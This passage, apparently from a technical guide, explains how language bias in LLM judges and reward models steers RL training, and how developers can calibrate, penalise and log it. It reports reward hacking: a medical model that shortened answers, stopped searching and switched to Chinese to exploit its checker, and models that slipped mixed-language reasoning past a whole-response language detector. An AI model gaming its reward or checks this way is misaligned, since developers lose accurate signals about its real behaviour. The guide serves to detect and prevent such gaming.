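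Quantile matching goes further when the answers are not parallel. It forces the same share of Chinese and English answers to pass at every cutoff score, which amounts to a quota for each language. Salvin and Hingmire warn that their version of the method removes real differences in quality along with the artificial ones.

Mahmood and colleagues offer a partial solution for teams with several judges. Their method, *double-centring*, has all the judges score the same answers in each language. It then removes whatever makes one judge's treatment of a language differ from the other judges' treatment of it:

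$$\text{correction} = \text{judge's mean in the language} - \text{judge's mean} - \text{language's mean} + \text{overall mean}$$

The developer subtracts this correction from the judge's scores in that language. If the Chinese answers really are worse, all the judges should score them lower, and the method keeps that difference. The researchers recommend at least three judges and 30 shared tasks. In their test, double-centring raised the agreement between judge rankings in different languages from 0.650 to 0.902.

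Double-centring also keeps any bias that the judges share. If it were applied to the English and Chinese scores of the four judges in the 23-language study, every judge would score Chinese 0.08 points higher than English, which is the average gap across the four. M-Prometheus would switch from favouring English to slightly favouring Chinese.

Mahmood and colleagues also report that double-centring raised a five-judge panel's agreement with M-RewardBench's preference labels from 68.7% to 76.6%. That gain is puzzling, because the five corrections for each language sum to zero, so they can't change the panel's average. Rounding may have broken exact ties, which the researchers counted as disagreements. Until someone explains the gain, it is weak evidence that double-centring makes judges more accurate.

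The researchers acknowledge that removing a shared bias requires an outside reference, such as human ratings. For English and Chinese, bilingual raters could score a sample of ordinary answers in both languages on one scale. Subtracting the gap between the raters' average English and Chinese scores from the judge's gap would then estimate the bias. In the chatbot example, if raters scored the English answers 0.4 points higher on average, that would show that the unbiased judge needed no correction.

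## Keeping the bias out of training

Calibration adjusts the scores of existing answers. Training shifts a model toward answers that score higher, so an evaluator that overrates one language can change which language the model writes in.

### How an offset steers a model

GRPO, the group-based method described earlier, reinforces each sampled answer according to its *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

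Here $r_i$ is the answer's reward, $\bar r$ is the group's average and $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation. Suppose all the answers are equally good, a share $p$ of them is in English, and the evaluator adds $b$ to every English answer. The average rises by $pb$. Before the division by $\sigma_r$, each English answer therefore gains $b - pb = b(1-p)$ and each Chinese answer loses $pb$. If two of eight answers are in English and $b$ is 0.4, each English answer gains 0.3 and each Chinese answer loses 0.1. If all eight are in the same language, the bias has no effect.

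Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify the effect. When the eight rewards differ only because of language, their standard deviation is $b\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, or 0.17, and the advantages become +1.73 and −0.58. Because $b$ cancels, an offset of 0.04 would produce the same advantages as one of 0.4. If the answers also vary in quality, independently of language and with a standard deviation of 1, the average English answer's advantage is only about 0.3. An offset therefore has the most influence on questions where the model's answers are otherwise nearly equal.

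The model must also sometimes answer Chinese questions in English already, because the offset alone can't teach the habit to a model that never does. If it answers 1% of Chinese questions in English, about 8% of groups of eight answers will include at least one in English.

Methods that don't compare groups can have the same weakness. For ChatGLM, Hou and colleagues took the reward of each new answer and subtracted the reward of a reference answer to the same question, which the model had written before this stage of training. This removes differences between questions. If the reference answer is in Chinese, the subtraction also removes the offset from new Chinese answers, but a new English answer keeps the whole of $b$.

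### A medical model that switched to Chinese

*What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that switched from English to Chinese during training. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on English medical questions and let it search the medical literature. A checker, GPT-4o-mini with an English prompt, split each answer into claims and labelled each claim as supported by the evidence, neutral or contradicted. Whenever the researchers changed the set-up to stop one shortcut, the model learned another.

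| Set-up | What the model did |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini as checker | Shortened its answers from 394 to 130 characters on average |
| Penalty for short answers added | Stopped searching in 98% of cases |
| Bonus of 0.1 for searching added | Shortened its answers again, to 141 characters |
| Limits on searches, checks and turns added | Wrote 64.4% of its answers in Chinese |

Ji and colleagues conclude that the checker treated Chinese answers more leniently. They say these answers earned a similar reward for matching the reference answer but were less likely to be labelled "contradicted". Adding "Always respond in English" to the prompt and retraining the model eliminated the Chinese answers.

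Their reward formula casts some doubt on this explanation. It multiplies a base score by a factor between 0 and 2 that depends on the checker's labels. Exact agreement with the reference makes up 58% of the base score, word overlap 25% and sufficient length 17%. A free-text answer will rarely match the reference exactly, and a Chinese answer shares almost no words with an English reference. A Chinese answer that is long enough therefore has a base score of about 0.17, compared with 0.21 for an English answer with typical overlap.

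Even if the checker supported every claim, the Chinese answer would earn at most about 0.33. An English answer with the average support rate of 86% would earn between 0.35 and 0.40, assuming a fully confident checker. Switching to Chinese would then pay only on questions where the English answers got worse labels than usual. (The averages come from test questions, and rewards during training may have differed.)

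The researchers may still be right that the checker, which was designed for English, caused the model's shift away from English, but confirming this would require the checker's labels for the same answers in both languages. The result comes from a single training run, and the researchers saw no such shift with Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-4B.

### Mixing languages because it works

A model can also switch languages because switching helps it find correct answers. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on Chinese versions of 500 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, switched between Chinese and English on 8.8% of them, while QwQ-32B-Preview, a related model trained with rewards for correct results, switched on 77.4%.

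The researchers then examined successive versions of another model, Tina-Open-RS1, during its reinforcement learning. Language mixing increased as training went on. Within each group, mixed answers did better than single-language ones, so GRPO reinforced them. The reward depended on the final result, and translating the reasoning would not have changed that reward, so this isn't judge bias.

The benefit of the mixing itself is less certain. When Li and colleagues prevented QwQ-32B-Preview from writing English in response to Chinese prompts, its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on the 500 problems but rose on fill-in questions from the Chinese college entrance exam. Blocking English also forces the model into wording it would not otherwise produce, so part of the 5.6-point loss may come from that forced wording rather than from the lack of mixing.

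A language shift can spread to questions where it does harm. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), researchers split school science questions into two sets, A and B. They trained a model to answer A correctly when it reasoned in English and to refuse when it reasoned in Chinese. On B, they trained the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers on B alone. The model moved towards Chinese reasoning on both sets, and its performance on A collapsed. The researchers set up this conflict deliberately, but they did not directly reward the use of either language.

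A developer who sees a shift towards English can look for the cause by translating high-reward English answers faithfully into Chinese and scoring them again with any explicit language reward switched off. If the scores fall, the evaluator is responding to the language or to the translation. If they stay the same, something else in the answers is probably earning the reward.

### What developers have measured

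ChatGLM's developers mention language mixing in the annotation rule described earlier, but they don't compare the reward model's scores for equivalent Chinese, English and mixed answers. They report how often the model agreed with people, which was 65% of the time for the larger version.

They did try to remove a bias towards long answers. They grouped the training comparisons by the difference in length between the two answers, then balanced each group so that the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. A developer could do the same with language by adding English–Chinese comparisons in which each language wins equally often. This would suit questions where the user accepts either language, but it would be wrong where an English reply deserves a penalty.

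Another part of ChatGLM's training could affect the offset. To keep scores from drifting, the team added the term

$$r(x,y_w)^2 + r(x,y_l)^2$$

to the quantity that training minimises, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. For any given difference between the two scores, this sum is smallest when one lies as far above zero as the other lies below it. The term therefore pulls Chinese pairs and English pairs towards the same centre, which the Bradley–Terry formula alone does not do. It could reduce an accidental offset, but if the English training answers really were better, it would hide that difference too.

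DeepSeek and Mistral reported on language mixing in their models' output, but not on how an evaluator scored it. Li and colleagues offer a little indirect evidence about Qwen. The base version of Qwen2.5-32B switched languages on 14.8% of the Chinese problems, compared with 8.8% for the chat version. They attribute the lower rate to training on mostly single-language examples and to preference training that rewarded single-language answers. If they are right about the preference training, Qwen's rewards discouraged mixing. But the figures don't show how much each kind of training contributed, or whether the reward model favoured purely English answers.

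### Penalties for mixed text

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a penalty that NVIDIA used when training its models on human preferences. If a prompt was entirely in English and the model's reasoning or answer contained any non-English text, the response received the lowest score in the batch minus 10. Reward-model scores have no fixed limits, so subtracting from the lowest score ensures that penalised responses rank below the others.

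Such a large penalty also makes differences in quality among the other answers count for less. Suppose seven answers have an average reward of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while a mixed answer gets −12. The mixed answer's advantage is about −2.6, close to the lowest possible in a group of eight. The group's standard deviation rises to about 4, so a one-point difference between two of the other answers counts for about a quarter as much as before.

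The rule does not apply to Chinese prompts, so an English reply to a Chinese prompt keeps whatever score the reward model gives it. The rule can also penalise correct replies to English prompts. A user who asks in English how to write "thank you" in Chinese needs to see 谢谢, which would trigger the penalty.

The NVIDIA team trained its reward model partly on the HelpSteer3 comparisons, whose annotators were told to penalise replies in unexpected languages. The team also used a separate penalty to prevent language mixing, which suggests that it did not want to rely on the reward model alone.

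*SRPO* (2025), from the Chinese company Kuaishou, uses a much smaller penalty. A correct answer earns 1 point, the right format adds 0.2, and any mixing of languages subtracts 0.1. With the right format, a correct answer that mixes languages therefore earns 1.1 points, far more than the 0.2 for a wrong answer in one language.

The effect of the 0.1 penalty depends on the other answers in the group. If half the answers are wrong, the standard deviation is about 0.5, and the penalty lowers an answer's advantage by about 0.2. If all eight answers are correct and two are mixed, the penalty is the only difference in reward, and the mixed answers get an advantage of −1.73. However, SRPO drops questions from later rounds once every sampled answer is correct, which removes many of the cases where the penalty works best.

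A small fixed penalty can also be too small to offset the evaluator's bias. With the offset of 0.4 in the first example, a penalty of 0.1 would still leave English answers 0.3 points ahead. It is better to correct the measured offset first and then set a separate penalty for replies in the wrong language. Otherwise, the developer can't tell how much of the penalty cancels bias and how much enforces the user's choice of language.

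### How models get past a language detector

A language-consistency reward gives a model credit for using the expected language. In *Think Natively*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) used a very strict version to train a model called M-Thinker. A response got −1 unless an automatic detector found only the question's language in both the reasoning and the answer. A correct response that passed earned 1 point, plus up to 1 more if DeepSeek-V3 judged that its reasoning agreed with the model's own reasoning in English. Nearly 100% of M-Thinker's responses passed the language check.

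The check could miss mixed-language reasoning. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the M-Thinker training with different base models, using French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai as the training languages. The resulting models often filled their reasoning with Chinese and English words and still passed, because the detector gave a single result for the whole response.

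Wang and colleagues then measured the share of reasoning steps in the expected language, treating each line as a step and ignoring lines that contained only mathematics:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{steps in the expected language}}{\text{all steps containing ordinary language}}$$

One paper counted responses that were both correct and consistent. When the share of steps required for consistency rose from 80% to 95%, M-Thinker's result fell from 38.2% to 22.9%. The result for the paper's own method, which trains on this finer measure, fell only from 37.9% to 34.3%.

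The coarse detector was only part of the problem, since a simpler reward that also judged whole responses worked fairly well. Wang and colleagues blame the combination of the detector and the reward for matching English reasoning. That reward encouraged the model to keep using English and Chinese patterns, and the detector didn't prevent this. Chinese was not one of the training languages, so the experiment doesn't show how often the same thing would happen with Chinese questions.

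Their alternative tightens the language requirement gradually. At first, only 10% of steps must be in the expected language. Once 90% of the correct, properly formatted responses meet the current requirement, it rises by 10 percentage points, up to 95%. A correct response earns 1 point, plus 0.1 for meeting the requirement, while a wrong one earns only 0.1 in total, so using the right language can't make up for a wrong result.

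On a set of difficult mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way gave correct and consistent responses 32.3% of the time, compared with 23.4% for the M-Thinker version. When the researchers instead rewarded every increase in consistency from the start, the model changed language faster but was less accurate, which supports the gradual approach.

### Allowing English terms in Chinese answers

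A strict rule against mixing languages can penalize Chinese that bilingual readers would accept. Li and colleagues quote a model that wrote 这看起来有点像 Cauchy 方程的变种 ("this looks a bit like a variant of the Cauchy equation") and 我记得有 polynomial long division 这种方法 ("I remember there is a method called polynomial long division"). The first sentence keeps only a mathematician's name in English. SRPO's rule covers any mixing, so it could deduct 0.1 from each response, the same as for a response that switches to English halfway through.

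Checking line by line doesn't entirely solve this. The second sentence is Chinese in structure, but most of its characters are English letters, so a detector could label the whole line English. A long Chinese line can also contain an unnecessary English clause and still be labelled Chinese.

A better check would first remove formulas, code, names and an approved list of technical terms, then look for English phrases and sentences in what remains. Li and colleagues' detector already ignores mathematical notation. The list of approved terms should depend on the field. Yang and colleagues found many English terms in sentences from Chinese technical forums, but those terms would look out of place in a letter to a patient. Bilingual readers should test the check on acceptable and unacceptable language mixing before it affects rewards.

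The developer also has to decide whether the rule should cover the model's reasoning or only its answer. Users need an answer they can read, but mixing languages while reasoning may help the model find it. If users never see the reasoning, a penalty on the answer alone could keep any such benefit. People who check the reasoning for errors may still prefer it in one language, so the choice depends on who will read the reasoning.

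### Matching the prompt to the preferred answer

Some methods train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. If the two answers are in different languages, the language of the prompt affects what the model learns. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) tested this with EuroLLM-9B, a model for European languages. The model wrote 64 answers to each prompt in each language, and a reward model scored them. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one, and an answer scoring about two standard deviations below the average became the rejected one.

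The researchers built three versions of the training data, with the prompt in the language of the preferred answer, the language of the rejected answer, or a language chosen at random. Matching the prompt to the preferred answer worked best, and the model improved or stayed the same in every language except Italian. The other two versions made the model worse in most languages, by up to 4.7 points in French.

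A likely reason is that a prompt in the rejected answer's language teaches the model to answer in a different language from the user. If the preferred answer is in English and the rejected one is in Chinese, a Chinese prompt means the model is rewarded for answering a Chinese question in English. An English prompt would instead reward it for answering in the user's language. The study did not include Chinese, but the same reasoning should apply.

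An evaluator's bias can still enter the training data when the prompt is matched, because the evaluator decides which answer is preferred. If it overrates English, it will prefer the English answer to the Chinese one in too many pairs. Zhang and colleagues checked that their data did not consistently favour English over the other languages. A developer working with Chinese and English should make the same check and, where possible, keep the prompt and both answers in one language, so that a constant score offset between languages can't affect which answer is preferred.

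Zhang and colleagues also compared training on a fixed set of pairs with online training, in which the reward model keeps scoring the model's newest answers. On Danish tasks, the fixed set improved results by about 0.6 points, while online training produced almost no gain. They suggest that online training amplifies the reward model's biases. The test covered only one language and did not isolate those biases, so it does not show that online training creates a preference for English, but it does give a reason to monitor online training closely.

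### What to log during training

The average reward can look normal while the model's language is changing, so a developer who watches only the reward may get no warning. In one of the medical training runs, the checker's reward levelled off at about step 50. Answers became much shorter at about step 60, the number of searches fell at about step 110, and non-English text increased only at about step 140.

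| What to log | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Shares of Chinese, English and mixed text, separately for reasoning and answers, by language of the question | A drift away from the language users expect |
| Share of groups that contain answers in more than one language | How often an offset can affect training |
| Average reward for each language within those groups | Whether one language is gaining an advantage |
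| The evaluator's separate verdicts by language, such as "supported" and "contradicted" | Which part of the reward produces the advantage |
| Scores for recent answers and their translations | Whether the advantage remains when the content is the same |

The comparison should use answers to the same question. If English answers come mostly from easy questions, their average score can be higher without any bias. Even among answers to the same question, the English ones may be better, so the translated answers are also necessary. A fixed set of parallel answers is useful for checking a new evaluator, but an unchanged reward model will give that set the same scores throughout training. Fresh answers from the model being trained can reveal score bias on kinds of text it did not write before.

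The developer should record language use both in the answers sampled for training and in those users will receive. These can differ because training usually samples more varied text. The medical study's figure of 64.4% Chinese answers came from always choosing the most probable next token. Li and colleagues used the same method and found that DeepSeek-R1 mixed languages on more Chinese problems than DeepSeek-R1-Zero did, contrary to DeepSeek's account. They suggest that how tokens are chosen may explain the disagreement.

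Bilingual people should regularly read a random sample of answers and a sample of high-reward answers that switched language or only just passed the detector. They should rate the answers without seeing the rewards and mark whether each piece of English is a normal term or an unwanted switch. If they rate the Chinese and English answers equally but the evaluator keeps rewarding English more, the developer should pause training and correct the reward.
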